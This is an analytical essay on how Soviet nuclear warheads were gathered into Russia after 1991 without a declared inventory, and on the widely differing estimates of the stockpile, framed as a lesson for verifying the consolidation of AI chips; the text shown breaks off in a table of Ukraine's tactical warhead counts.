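# Counting and verifying Soviet warheads after 1991 without a declared inventory, and the lesson for consolidating AI chips

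## How Soviet warheads were gathered into Russia, and what was never declared

Between the late 1980s and November 1996, the Soviet military, and after 1991 the Russian military, brought nuclear warheads back to Russia from Eastern Europe and the other Soviet republics. Special trains carried thousands to depots, and Russian plants took many of them apart. Moscow never told other governments how many warheads it had at the start, and outsiders saw little of the arrivals and even less of the destruction. Their knowledge comes from officials' remarks, treaty lists of missiles and bombers, satellite pictures and later reconstruction. A newer idea is that states might gather AI chips (processors specialised for training or running large AI models) into monitored facilities or destroy them. Such an agreement could also begin without an agreed list of what exists.

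### The arsenal and its keepers

The Soviet Union left behind about 29,000 nuclear weapons, according to the estimate used in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn 2022). About 10,000 were strategic warheads on long-range missiles and heavy bombers that could reach the United States. Tactical, or non-strategic, warheads armed shorter-range weapons: artillery shells, mines, torpedoes, air-defence missiles and battlefield bombs. Budjeryn notes that the word "tactical" is now discredited, since even a small nuclear explosion would have strategic consequences, but uses it because officials did at the time.

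Foreign satellites could photograph the silos, submarines and bomber bases to which deployed strategic warheads were assigned, but they could not pick out a tactical weapon such as a nuclear artillery shell inside a bunker. (Arms controllers use the term national technical means for satellites and other remote sensors that one state uses to check another without entering its territory.) Tactical warheads were also far more scattered. Before August 1991 the military kept them in every Soviet republic, with the possible exception of Kyrgyzstan, whereas it kept strategic warheads only in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

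The 12th Main Directorate of the Soviet, and later Russian, defence ministry was responsible for storing and moving the warheads. *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity* (Handler, 1999) describes two tiers of storage. The directorate ran the large national-level depots, of which Russia had about 20 by the late 1990s, and the armed services ran smaller stores near their own bases, of which about 60 remained. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the two tiers together had several hundred sites. Russian experts whom Handler cites put the Soviet transport fleet at 120 to 160 special rail cars, enough to move about 800 weapons a month, or 1,500 in a crisis. A Russian newspaper reported in 1998, partly from an interview with an army officer, that a typical train had several ordinary-looking freight cars, of which only one or two held weapons and the rest were camouflage.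 A satellite might therefore spot such a train without revealing how many warheads were aboard.

The directorate's generals, who moved the warheads, also supplied much of the public information about the withdrawals.

### The withdrawals

The withdrawal of warheads into Russia began well before the Soviet Union fell. The CIA estimated in 1979 that the Soviet army had 23 nuclear storage sites in Eastern Europe, with room for 2,070 to 3,970 warheads. The army emptied such sites over roughly four years from 1987. Withdrawals inside the Soviet Union were quieter. Viktor Esin, a former general of the strategic missile forces, told Budjeryn that the military secretly began removing tactical weapons from the Baltic republics, Central Asia and the Caucasus in the late 1980s. When American newspapers reported such movements in June 1990, Moscow denied them. Russian generals did not confirm until 1992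 that the last warheads had left the Transcaucasus before the summer of 1990.

Some host governments did not know the status of the Soviet weapons on their territory. Handler retells a story from James Baker's memoirs. In February 1992, when Baker was US secretary of state, the president of Turkmenistan told him that the country still had three sets of Soviet tactical weapons. Baker already knew from American intelligence that Moscow had disarmed and deactivated them, but nobody had told the Turkmens.

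The dates below are from Handler, except the last Belarusian date, which is from the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*.

| Last warheads left | Territory | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| March 1990 | Czechoslovakia | Tactical |
| Mid-1990 | Poland, Hungary, the Transcaucasus | Tactical |
| June or July 1991 | East Germany | Tactical |
| End of 1991 | Central Asia and the remaining outer republics | Tactical |
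| April 1992 | Belarus | Tactical |
| Night of 5 to 6 May 1992 | Ukraine | Tactical |
| April 1995 | Kazakhstan | Strategic |
| June 1996 | Ukraine | Strategic |
| November 1996 | Belarus | Strategic |

The tactical warheads in Ukraine left within about four months, despite a suspension that President Leonid Kravchuk announced in March 1992. The strategic warheads took four years longer. Ukraine wanted compensation and security guarantees before giving them up, and Kazakhstan had similar disputes with Moscow. The first trainload of 60 strategic warheads did not leave Ukraine until March 1994. Belarus had started its shipments in July 1993, but its new president, Alexander Lukashenko, halted them in July 1995 with 18 missiles still in the country.

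Several of these dates are less certain than they look in a table. The Belarusian defence minister was already describing his country as free of tactical weapons on 24 April 1992, but a member of parliament later dated the last train to 27 April. On 6 May a CIA officer told the US Congress that Belarus had 50 to 100 weapons left. For Kazakhstan's last strategic warhead, a Russian military spokesman gave 24 April 1995 and a Kazakh minister gave 21 May. The discrepancies are only a matter of weeks, and nobody has based a charge of cheating on them, but they show that outsiders learned of each departure by being told about it.

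### The presidential pledges of 1991 and 1992

A failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 made American officials anxious about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. On 27 September President George Bush announced cuts that the United States would make without waiting for a treaty, and asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev responded with his own pledges on 5 October, and Boris Yeltsin restated and expanded them on Russia's behalf in January 1992. Together these statements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

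*An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (Skootsky, 1995) records what Bush and Gorbachev pledged in 1991. Bush undertook to withdraw and destroy American theatre weapons around the world, including artillery shells and warheads for short-range ballistic missiles. He would also remove tactical weapons from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft, destroying many and storing the rest. Gorbachev pledged that the Soviet Union would destroy all its nuclear artillery munitions, nuclear mines and warheads for tactical missiles. It would move tactical weapons from surface ships, multi-purpose submarines and naval aviation into central storage and destroy some of them. On 29 January 1992, Yeltsin specified the fractions Russia would eliminate in the categories to be partly destroyed: a third of its naval tactical warheads, half of its air-defence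 warheads and half of its tactical aircraft bombs.

The pledges also covered strategic forces. Gorbachev took 503 intercontinental missiles off alert, ordered heavy bombers' weapons into central storage and promised to go 1,000 warheads below the ceiling the two countries had just set by treaty.

None of the three presidents offered a data exchange or an inspection. NTI, a nuclear-security organisation in Washington, describes the initiatives as politically but not legally binding and as non-verifiable, but credits them with the withdrawal from service of perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, the deepest reduction in nuclear arsenals to date. The lack of data matters most for pledges to destroy a fraction of a category. If a Russian general announces that his country has destroyed half of its air-defence warheads, a foreign government can't work out how many remain unless it knows how many there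 were, and Russia had not published that number. Claims to have eliminated a whole category are also hard to check. A single surviving shell would disprove such a claim, but somebody would have to find it in a country with hundreds of places to keep one.

### What START I counted

The Soviet Union did declare some data under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which it signed with the United States on 31 July 1991, two months before Bush's announcement. The treaty limited each side to 1,600 strategic delivery vehicles (missiles and bombers) and 6,000 "accountable" warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles and no more than 1,100 on mobile missiles. To support these limits, the two governments exchanged lists of their long-range missiles, bombers and launchers, which they had first compiled in September 1990.

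The lists counted "accountable" warheads by attributing a fixed number to each type of missile: ten to an SS-18, ten to an SS-24, six to an SS-19 and one to an SS-25. Ukraine's 130 SS-19s and 46 SS-24s therefore counted as 1,240 warheads (780 plus 460), and Kazakhstan's 104 SS-18s counted as 1,040. This method worked well for missiles, because a silo is hard to hide and the attributed load was usually close to the real one. It was less reliable for bombers, because the air force could keep their weapons in a bunker nearby. Budjeryn found published figures for the air-launched cruise missiles in Ukraine that ranged from 588 to more than 1,000.

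Counting by missile confused even people close to the subject. In January 1992 Kravchuk complained that the treaty provided for eliminating 130 nuclear warheads in Ukraine, whereas his side had counted 176. Skootsky quotes him without comment, but the numbers fit a count of missiles, with 130 SS-19s and the 46 SS-24s that he wanted to add. Those 176 missiles carried 1,240 warheads.

A declared list also goes out of date. In September 1990 the Soviet Union declared 54 SS-25s in Belarus. The eventual number was 81, and Skootsky infers from remarks by the CIA's director, Robert Gates, that some of the increase may have come as late as December 1991. The increase does not suggest deceit, since the Soviet Union was still deploying the missile. But the treaty did not enter into force until 5 December 1994. By then all tactical warheads outside Russia had long since been removed, and trains had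 been taking strategic ones out of Ukraine for nine months.

The larger omissions were deliberate, because START I was a treaty about launchers. It did not cover tactical warheads or any warheads in storage, whether they were spares, reloads or retired models awaiting dismantlement. It also did not require either side to destroy any warheads. The United States cut up its surplus B-52s with a falling steel blade and left the wreckage in the desert for three months so that Russian satellites could see it, but a warhead taken off a dismantled missile could go into a bunker intact, and the treaty no longer covered it. In 1999 Handler was still asking Russia to disclose its stockpile, its storage capacity or its rate of dismantlement, any one of which would have settled most of his questions.

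### Joint control without procedures

The republics that were about to give up warheads obtained a written promise of a joint role in dismantling tactical weapons. On 21 December 1991, as the Soviet Union dissolved, the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan signed an agreement on nuclear weapons in Alma-Ata. Article 6, as printed in the Council of Europe's *Agreements establishing the Commonwealth of Independent States* (1994), required the three non-Russian states to ensure that tactical weapons were withdrawn by 1 July 1992 to central bases next to the manufacturing plants "for dismantling under joint control". The version that Handler prints has "joint supervision" instead. In English, "joint control" could mean a share in command and "joint supervision" a right to watch, and nothing in the article shows which was meant.

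Nine days later, in Minsk, the members of the new Commonwealth of Independent States signed a further agreement on strategic forces. Article 4 set the end of 1994 as the date for dismantling the strategic weapons in Ukraine and repeated the July 1992 date for the tactical ones. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine were to take part in destroying the weapons located in Belarus and Ukraine, "under the joint control of the commonwealth states". The clause does not mention Kazakhstan, whose president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, had refused to commit to giving up the strategic missiles.

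Neither article provides for inspectors, a list of warheads, access to the plant or a remedy if Russia refused that access. The republics had therefore undertaken to hand over the warheads by a fixed date in return for a right that nobody had defined. Article 4 of the Alma-Ata agreement made any decision to *use* the weapons subject to procedures that the four states would draw up jointly, but the drafters wrote no such requirement for destroying them. The omission is understandable, since they had three weeks to negotiate in a collapsing state and the urgent question that December was who could launch the missiles.

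### What a verifier would have needed

To confirm that the warheads leaving Ukrainian depots were dismantled, a foreign government, or Ukraine itself, would have needed a baseline declaration, which is the owner's initial statement of how many warheads exist and where they are. Inspectors can then check every later change against it. START I provided something like this for missiles, but Russia gave no such declaration of the warheads themselves, with their types, serial numbers and bunkers.

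Verifying the transfer would also have required a count at both ends of the railway line. Kravchuk said that 35 per cent of the tactical weapons had left Ukraine by 24 January 1992 and half by 6 February. These figures were of limited use because the total was undeclared, and they covered only departures. The only evidence of arrivals was the word of the 12th Main Directorate.

Matching totals would not have proved that the warheads destroyed were the ones from Ukraine, because warheads in closed containers look much alike. A Russian plant could have taken apart an old shell from its own store, reported it as one from Ukraine, and kept the newer Ukrainian shell. Inspectors guard against this with a chain of custody, which is an unbroken record, backed by tags, seals or observers, showing that the item destroyed is the one the owner declared.

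Then someone has to see the destruction. Dismantling a warhead means separating its explosive from its nuclear components. Officials and journalists often used looser terms, and much of what passed for disarmament in these years fell short of dismantlement. In December 1993, for example, Ukraine announced that it had deactivated 17 SS-24 missiles by removing more than 100 warheads. This mattered because the missiles were no longer ready to fire, but the warheads remained intact.

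The baseline is the one requirement that the others cannot replace. Without it, even perfect seals and attentive observers would show how many warheads Russia had destroyed but not how many it still had.

Inspectors check a declaration for correctness and completeness. It is *correct* if the declared items are as the owner described them, and *complete* if the owner has declared all the items that exist. Suppose a state declares 1,000 warheads, 100 in each of ten bunkers, and inspectors find 100 in nine of the bunkers but only 90 in the tenth. They then know that the declaration is incorrect by 10. If the state keeps another 150 warheads in an eleventh, unlisted bunker, the declaration is also incomplete by 150, and inspectors cannot discover this by checking the ten listed bunkers, however carefully they do it. After they watch the destruction of all 990 warheads they found, the state could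 report that it has none left while still holding 150.

Incorrect figures in a declaration are not always deliberate. In 1997 and again in 1998, the US Department of Energy published the number of warheads its Pantex plant in Texas had dismantled each year. The figure for 1991 was 1,707 in the first set and 1,667 in the second. The department attributed such differences to accounting mistakes, not lost warheads. Handler thought similar errors in a Russian declaration would be useful, because discussing them would teach each side how the other kept its records. Completeness is harder to check than correctness, because an inspector can check it only with evidence from outside the declaration. Russia declared no total for its warheads in the 1990s, so foreign governments had no figure to check for correctness and had to rely on their own estimates of what else might exist.

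## Estimating the number of warheads without a declaration

Outsiders could not count Russia's warheads directly. They could estimate how much plutonium and enriched uranium the Soviet Union had made, count missiles and aircraft, photograph storage sites, or collect what officials let slip. To turn any of these into a number of warheads, they needed a ratio, such as warheads per missile or per bunker, which they usually had to assume.

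### Material, launchers and bunkers

Analysts can estimate a warhead count from fissile material by dividing the plutonium and highly enriched uranium a country has produced by the amount in a typical warhead. This gives the number of warheads the country could have built, which may be well above the number it did build. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI estimates that in January 2026 North Korea had enough material for at least 90 warheads but had probably assembled only about 60. Factory output can also overstate the size of an old arsenal. According to a 1992 US government statement that Handler cites, the Soviet Union recycled nuclear material from dismantled warheads into new ones, so a count of every warhead that ever left the assembly plants would include many that no longer existed. An analyst has to subtract the retirements year by year, and outsiders lacked the production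 records to do this.

Analysts can estimate strategic warheads by counting delivery vehicles, as START I did, but the result depends on how many warheads they assume each vehicle carries. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), a table that American researchers update every year, assigns three warheads to each of Russia's 180 mobile Yars missiles, or 540 in all. The previous year's table (2025) assigned four to each of the same number of missiles, or 720.

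Warhead loads are much harder to guess for tactical weapons, because most of the guns, aircraft and ships that can fire a nuclear weapon also fire ordinary ones, and a photograph doesn't show which of them have a nuclear role. In November 1991, American intelligence analysts assessed how Gorbachev's pledges would affect the Soviet arsenal. Their declassified memorandum, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991), counts about 1,200 short-range missile launchers in active units, 9,000 nuclear-capable artillery pieces and 6,700 nuclear-capable aircraft. It then estimates 2,500 to 6,000 warheads for the missiles, 1,500 to 3,000 shells for the artillery and 2,000 to 3,500 weapons for tactical aircraft. These figures imply two to five warheads for each missile launcher but only one shell for every three to six guns, so an analyst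 who assumed one warhead per launcher would have counted far too few missile warheads and far too many artillery shells. Even with the resources of American intelligence, the memorandum could only put the total between 7,500 and 15,000 tactical warheads.

Storage capacity in principle sets an upper limit on the number of warheads, since a country can't keep more than it has room for. Handler calculated Russia's storage capacity in 1998 from the number of sites and how many warheads each type could hold.

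| Type of store | Sites | Warheads per site | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| National-level depots | 20 | 240–400 | 4,800–8,000 |
| Stores at long-range missile bases | 19 | Varies | 180–500 |
| Stores at heavy bomber bases | 3 | 350–400 | 1,050–1,200 |
| Other service stores | 40 | 100–200 | 4,000–8,000 |
| All stores | 82 | | 10,030–17,700 |

The estimate of a national depot's capacity came from a Russian newspaper report, which described six to eight storage facilities with 40 to 50 "special items" in each. For the service stores, Handler used Russian accounts and old American intelligence estimates. He thought the true total might be 10,000 to 13,000, because analyses made after 1989 suggested that the service stores held fewer weapons than the older estimates had assumed.

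A store may also be half empty or overfull. In October 1991 American analysts counted 146 sites serving Soviet tactical forces, made up of 28 national depots and 118 sites that directly supported particular units. If these had the same capacities as Handler's, the 118 smaller sites alone had room for 11,800 to 23,600 warheads, while the analysts believed that 7,500 to 15,000 existed. A few months later, as the tactical weapons were coming back to Russia, General Sergei Zelentsov, then head of the 12th Main Directorate, reportedly said that every storage facility was full. Two Russian researchers, Anton Surikov and Igor Sutyagin, estimated in 1994 that the rear-area stores had been filled to between 118 and 207 per cent of capacity after the withdrawals. If officers will fill a store to twice its intended capacity, that capacity is only a loose upper limit on the stockpile.

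### The American estimates, 1991 to 1998

US officials had satellites, informants and intercepted communications, and they gave Congress and the press an estimate of the number of warheads nearly every year. Handler collected their statements.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Warheads of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
| December 1991 | CIA | 30,000 in the Soviet Union |
| January 1992 | General Colin Powell | 27,000 in the Commonwealth of Independent States |
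| May 1992 | CIA | 30,000, plus or minus 5,000 |
| February 1993 | CIA | 30,000 in the former Soviet Union, 27,000 of them in Russia |
| January 1994 | CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | 27,000 in Russia |
| March 1994 | Defense Secretary William Perry | 25,000 |
| October 1995 | Perry, with a margin added by the Pentagon | 20,000, plus or minus 3,000 |
| June 1996 | State Department | Roughly 25,000 |
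| March 1997 | General Eugene Habiger, US Strategic Command | 20,000 to 25,000 |
| November 1997 | Pentagon | 25,000, as of January 1997 |
| March 1998 | Handler's sum from Habiger's tactical figure | 23,000 to 28,000 |

The margin in the May 1992 estimate matters more than the central number. Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's national intelligence officer for strategic programmes, told a congressional committee the margin to give "a sense of how uncertain it is". In February 1993 he told senators that American intelligence had a good understanding of where the weapons were but no complete accounting database of them, so any total was "subject to considerable uncertainty". The 1992 estimate's range of 25,000 to 35,000 covers every central figure in the table up to 1994. The drop in the estimates from 30,000 to 27,000 and then 25,000 is therefore not evidence that Russia had fewer warheads, since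 officials could have given all three numbers for the same stockpile.

Perry's 1995 range of 17,000 to 23,000 warheads falls wholly below the CIA's range, but it is weak evidence of a real reduction. Eight months later the State Department again gave a figure of 25,000, and Russia can't have rebuilt 5,000 warheads in that time. Different departments were probably using different estimates, or estimates of different dates. In April 1996, for instance, the Pentagon again mentioned 27,000 warheads, but as the number Russia had *inherited*.

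Allied governments were no more precise. In July 1991, the British defence minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that the Soviet forces had "in excess of 25,000" warheads, but gave no upper limit (Hansard, 1991).

### Tactical estimates that rose during disarmament

American estimates of Russia's tactical warheads rose between 1994 and 1998, when Russia was supposed to be destroying them. In September 1994 the Pentagon estimated 6,000 to 13,000. In March 1997 Habiger, who commanded American long-range nuclear forces, said 7,000 to more than 12,000, and a year later he said 17,000 to 22,000. Even the low end of his 1998 range was above 15,000, which was the high end of American intelligence's range in November 1991, before Russia had acted on the pledges.

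The figures may differ because Habiger's included retired warheads waiting for dismantlement. In 1998 he spoke of the "gross number" of tactical weapons, while the earlier figures may have covered only weapons still in service. His numbers for 1997 lend this some support. He gave a total of 20,000 to 25,000 warheads, and the Pentagon put strategic weapons at around 6,000. If tactical weapons came to about 12,000, then between 2,000 and 7,000 warheads belonged to neither group, and retired tactical warheads are the obvious candidates.

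If Habiger counted everything except the 6,000 strategic weapons as tactical in 1998, his 1997 total would give 14,000 to 19,000 tactical warheads, which is 3,000 below the new range of 17,000 to 22,000 at each end. A broader definition could therefore account for most of the rise. Handler, who quotes the testimony, reports no definition from either year that would show whether the definition changed.

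Handler's storage figures make the 1998 range look high as well. Russia had room for 8,800 to 16,000 warheads, not counting the stores at missile and bomber bases, so even Habiger's lowest figure exceeded the highest estimate of the space. Some stores were overfilled, so this does not rule the figure out. But in April 1998, a month after Habiger's testimony, NATO and Russian ambassadors met to discuss nuclear weapons, and the Associated Press reported afterwards that Russia was believed to have no more than 12,000 tactical weapons. The two figures came from the same side but differed by at least 5,000 warheads.

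### Mikhailov's remarks

Viktor Mikhailov, the minister of atomic energy, was the Russian best placed to speak publicly about the warheads, because his ministry's plants built and dismantled them. He often did, and Handler lists his statements.

In February 1992 the *Washington Post* asked Mikhailov about the common estimate of 27,000 Soviet warheads. He called it "the lowest estimate" and said it was accurate to within 15 to 20 per cent. The newspaper added 20 per cent to 27,000 and reported that the arsenal could be as large as 32,000. Neither number came from Mikhailov. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that studied nuclear arsenals, had published 27,000 as its estimate for July 1991, and Powell had used the same figure in January 1992.

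His later statements are hard to reconcile with one another:

- In April 1992 he told a visiting group of physicians that the arsenal had shrunk by 15 to 20 per cent since 1986.
- In July 1992 he said that Russia had more than 25,000 "warheads, mines and shells".
- In December 1992 he told the Russian parliament that if dismantling stopped, Russia would have 35,000 warheads at the end of the century and the United States 10,000.
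- In May 1993 he said that Russia had dismantled about 13,000 since 1987.
- In June 1993 he said that there had been more than 40,000 at the beginning of 1986 and that the number had since fallen by nearly 15,000.
- In September 1993 the *New York Times* reported, from an NRDC study, that he had put the 1986 arsenal at 45,000.

The last figure, 45,000, caused a stir because it was well above Western governments' Cold War estimates. NRDC subtracted the 13,000 dismantled warheads from it to get 32,000 for 1993, but the statement of June 1993 gives a little over 25,000 for the same year. If the arsenal had shrunk by only 15 to 20 per cent from 45,000, it would have stood at about 36,000 to 38,000 in 1992. One man's remarks over about twenty months therefore support estimates from 25,000 to 38,000 warheads for 1992 and 1993.

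Some of this may be imprecise wording. "Dismantled since 1987" and "reduced since 1986" need not mean the same thing, because new production would offset part of the dismantling. Mikhailov may also have meant the Soviet Union in one interview and Russia in another. On 1 October 1993, five days after the *New York Times* story, his ministry's information directorate announced that data obtained by collating the minister's speeches "does not correspond to reality and henceforth, cannot be taken into account". The directorate gave no figure of its own, so its statement does not show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

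Analysts kept using the remarks because little else was available from the Russian side. A specialist at Chelyabinsk-70, one of the two Russian weapons laboratories, had said in 1992 that 30,000 warheads was the most reliable figure, though not an official one. The CIA had been giving the same figure since December 1991.

### Arbatov's 21,700

Alexei Arbatov, deputy chairman of the defence committee in the Russian parliament, estimated the tactical warheads of 1991 by category, which is more useful than a total. The table compares his figures, as Handler reproduces them, with NRDC's for July 1991 and the ranges in the American intelligence memorandum of that November.

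| Tactical warheads for | Arbatov | NRDC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range missiles | 4,000 | 2,800 | 2,500–6,000 |
| Artillery | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500–3,000 |
| Land mines | 700 | None listed | 50–200 |
| Land-based air defence | 3,000 | 2,800 | None listed |
| Tactical aircraft | 7,000 | 4,000 | 2,000–3,500 |
| Ships and submarines | 3,000 | 2,200 | 1,000–2,000 |
| Naval aircraft | 2,000 | 1,200 | 300–800 |
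| Total | 21,700 | 15,000 | 7,500–15,000 |

The three sources roughly agree on artillery shells and missile warheads. Nearly half of the gap between Arbatov's and NRDC's estimates comes from tactical aircraft, whose bombs are among the hardest weapons to count from outside. The intelligence memorandum's estimate differs partly because the Director of Central Intelligence's definition of tactical forces includes air-defence missiles on ships but does not mention those on land, for which Arbatov gave 3,000.

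Arbatov's total seemed to confirm the higher estimates of the whole arsenal. The START I data exchange of September 1990 implies about 10,779 deployed strategic warheads, using the more realistic bomber loads of the later START II treaty. Adding Arbatov's 21,700 gives 32,479, very close to the 32,400 obtained by raising 27,000 by 20 per cent, as the *Washington Post* did in 1992.

Handler saw that the agreement between the two figures might confirm nothing. He wrote that Arbatov's figure appeared to come from independent sources, but that Arbatov could also have "backed out" the number by subtracting the strategic warheads from the newspaper's total. In that case the 32,479 would only repeat the *Post*'s figure. The breakdown by category doesn't rule this out, since anyone can divide a total into plausible round numbers. Settling the question would require knowing how Arbatov arrived at,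 say, 7,000 aircraft bombs.

Arbatov's table helps explain Habiger's "gross number". Arbatov estimated that by 1997 Russia had withdrawn 17,900 of its 21,700 tactical warheads from service, leaving 3,800. If most of the withdrawn warheads were still intact in storage, the gross number would have been close to 20,000, which is within Habiger's range. If Russia had instead destroyed 80 per cent of the warheads it had promised to eliminate, as its diplomats told NATO in April 1998, then about 11,000 were gone and a little under 11,000 remained, which is near the figure in press reports of the same meeting. On Arbatov's baseline, the 1998 disagreement could have been about how many warheads Russia had destroyed, and outsiders had little evidence of that beyond Russia's own statements.

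### Counting military units

Sutyagin, one of the two researchers who had estimated the overfilling of the stores, later tried to avoid the inherited numbers altogether by building an estimate from the organisation of the Russian armed forces in *Atomic Accounting* (2012). He had been a Soviet air-defence officer and had worked at the Russian Academy of Sciences before moving to the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London.

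One estimate starts from the claim that Russian planners assign nuclear warheads to a unit, such as a missile brigade, an air regiment or a ship, according to its tasks. All units of one type receive the same number, however many launchers or aircraft each has. The 12th Main Directorate has a standing order to issue that number when the General Staff gives the instruction. An outsider who knows how many warheads each type of unit is assigned, and how many such units there are, can therefore multiply the two to estimate the total.

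Sutyagin first listed the units that could deliver a nuclear weapon and decided which of them still had a nuclear role. He then inferred how many warheads each type of unit received, based on historical deployments, interviews with former officers and the unit's likely targets. A Scud missile brigade, for instance, received up to 18 warheads for its 12 or so launchers, enough for one and a half salvoes. At that rate, the 53 Scud brigades he counted for 1988 would have had 954 warheads.

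Air defence shows how much judgement the second step needs. Sutyagin assigned 68 warheads to the 68 interceptor missiles around Moscow, which he thought too inaccurate to work without a nuclear charge. For the 98 battalions with modern anti-aircraft missiles, he could not decide whether to count one warhead each or none. Nuclear anti-aircraft missiles made sense against large formations of high-flying bombers, which no longer seemed a likely threat. The missiles also spend their ten-year service life in sealed containers, where nobody could service a nuclear warhead. His estimate for the air-defence forces was therefore 68 to 166 warheads.

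Sutyagin's total for 2012 was 860 to 1,040 warheads assigned to units. The usual estimate at the time, from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and SIPRI, was about 2,000. Most of the difference was in the navy, where he estimated 330 warheads instead of about 700, and the air force, where he estimated 334 instead of about 730. He objected that the older figures relied on warhead loads for ships and aircraft whose source was not explained. He also objected that they were estimates from the 1990s, reduced whenever a Russian official announced a percentage cut. At least four of those early estimates differed by up to 10,000 warheads, so there was no reliable number to apply the cuts to.

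Assigned warheads are only part of the stockpile, and Sutyagin needed further assumptions to estimate the rest. He added about 155 for ships and guns under repair, 400 as a strategic reserve, 50 spares and 330 undergoing refurbishment, for a total of about 1,900. The evidence for these additions is thin. He set the reserve at roughly a third of the assigned warheads because a Russian website reported 1,370 warheads for 661 Scud launchers in 1989. The website cited a Warsaw Pact statement for the number, but Sutyagin notes that the published text of the statement contains no such figure. He set spares at one-thirtieth because Russian sources gave 1,272 to 1,280 warheads for the missiles in Ukraine, slightly more than the 1,240 attributed to them under START I.

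Sutyagin based his estimate for refurbishment on Mikhailov's "15 to 20 per cent" remark of February 1992, which he took as a hint at the share of warheads the ministry was holding for servicing. The *Washington Post* had read the same remark as a margin of error. Either reading is possible, so an estimate designed to be independent of the old numbers depends in part on one of the least reliable of them.

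Sutyagin also left out surplus warheads waiting for dismantlement. If Russia kept several thousand of these, as other researchers believed, his method would not detect them, because they are not assigned to any unit. The method estimates how many warheads the Russian armed forces plan to use. That number may matter more to military planners, but a verifier checking whether a declaration is complete needs to know about every warhead that exists.

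Sutyagin tested the method by applying it to earlier years. For 1988 it gives about 20,400 tactical warheads. A Ukrainian state institute had reported in 1999 that Soviet forces held 18,020 at the end of the 1980s, which Sutyagin raised by a fifth, to 21,600, to allow for refurbishment. He trusted the report because the institute answered directly to Ukraine's president and could have used Soviet planning documents left in the country. But by his own account, the institute came directly under the president only in 2002, three years after the report. For 1991 the method gives 13,000, the same as an estimate by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and for 2005 about 3,200. The fall from 1991 to 2005 agrees with a Russian official's statement that the tactical stockpile had shrunk by 75 per cent. This comparison tests only the ratio, because the percentage would be the same if all his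 assignment rules were too low by half.

Arbatov's estimate of 21,700 warheads for 1991 is two-thirds higher than Sutyagin's. Handler presents Arbatov's figure as weapons in service, so a difference in definitions does not obviously explain the gap. Both men were well-informed Russians who published in the West, and they disagreed by almost 9,000 warheads about the size of the stockpile when the reductions began.

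### The estimates of 2025 and 2026

Russia has still not declared its tactical warheads, but the estimates are now much smaller and closer together. For several years up to 2025, the US government gave a range of 1,000 to 2,000, down from 2,000 to 4,000 about fifteen years earlier. In March 2026, US Strategic Command published a fuller estimate of approximately 4,600 Russian warheads, with 2,600 for strategic forces and "up to 2,000" for shorter-range ones. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first such disclosure by the US government in more than three decades. The gap was slightly less than three decades, because the Pentagon had published its total of 25,000 in November 1997.

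Most other writers use the independent estimate by Kristensen, Korda and their co-authors at the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* puts the whole military stockpile at about 4,309 warheads. Their 2026 figure is about 4,400, consisting of 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, 810 strategic warheads in storage and 1,794 tactical ones. They separately count about 1,020 retired warheads, which they describe as largely intact and waiting to be dismantled.

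Kristensen and colleagues say they do not have a high degree of confidence in the figure of 1,794, despite its apparent precision. It is also not an independent check on Strategic Command. Their strategic estimate already matched the Command's, so they revised their tactical estimate in response to the Command's total. Most of the increase since 2025 comes from this revision, not from newly detected Russian warheads. They warn that governments and researchers cite one another until an estimate seems well supported, and that much of the public information starts with the US military, which tends to prefer worst-case figures.

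Other sources provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Hans Kristensen, who works on the Federation of American Scientists' estimates, has also contributed to SIPRI's annual estimates, as Sutyagin pointed out in 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) takes its number of deployed Russian warheads from the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 estimate.

Critics disagree about whether the Federation's figures are too low or too high. Schneider (2023) argues that they are too low and mostly undocumented. Riddle's *Russia’s Tactical Nuclear Weapons*, an undated article in an online journal about Russia, puts the real arsenal at about 520 warheads. It reduces Sutyagin's numbers for each type of weapon, arguing that a maintenance base can prepare warheads for only one unit at a time and that some missile brigades have no such base. The result may be a fair estimate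 of what Russia could use at short notice, but it is not an estimate of how many warheads exist, because the article assumes that the rest are probably awaiting dismantlement.

The American government's range for tactical warheads was 5,000 wide in 1998 and 1,000 wide in 2025, although the true number might have been well outside the range in both cases. The uncertainty has not shrunk relative to the size of the estimates, since the top of the range was about 30 per cent above the bottom in 1998 and double the bottom in 2025. Estimates of strategic warheads are likely to get worse too. Russia reported 1,549 deployed strategic warheads in September 2022 under New START, a 2010 treaty that limited them. It suspended its participation in 2023 and has reported nothing since, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

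## Counting the warheads that left Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

The warheads in a single republic should have been easier to count than the whole Soviet arsenal. They were in a limited number of depots, they went to Russia by rail, and both governments involved had reasons to keep track of them. But the same organization, the 12th Main Directorate, handled the warheads at both ends of the journey, so a third country had no separate Ukrainian and Russian counts to compare.

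### Ukraine's tactical warheads

Officials and newspapers gave very different figures for the number of tactical warheads in Ukraine before the withdrawal. Kravchuk's figure below is from *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994*, and the others are from Handler.

| Date | Who gave the figure | Tactical warheads at the start |
|---|---|---|
| January 1992 | *Krasnaya Zvezda*, the army newspaper | 2,605 |
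| February 1992 | President Kravchuk | 2,200 |
| March 1992 | *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, a Moscow daily | About 5,560 (implied) |
| May 1992 | Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov | About 4,000 (implied) |
| June 1996 | General Yevgeny Maslin, 12th Main Directorate | About 2,000 |
| June 1996 | White House | 2,500 |

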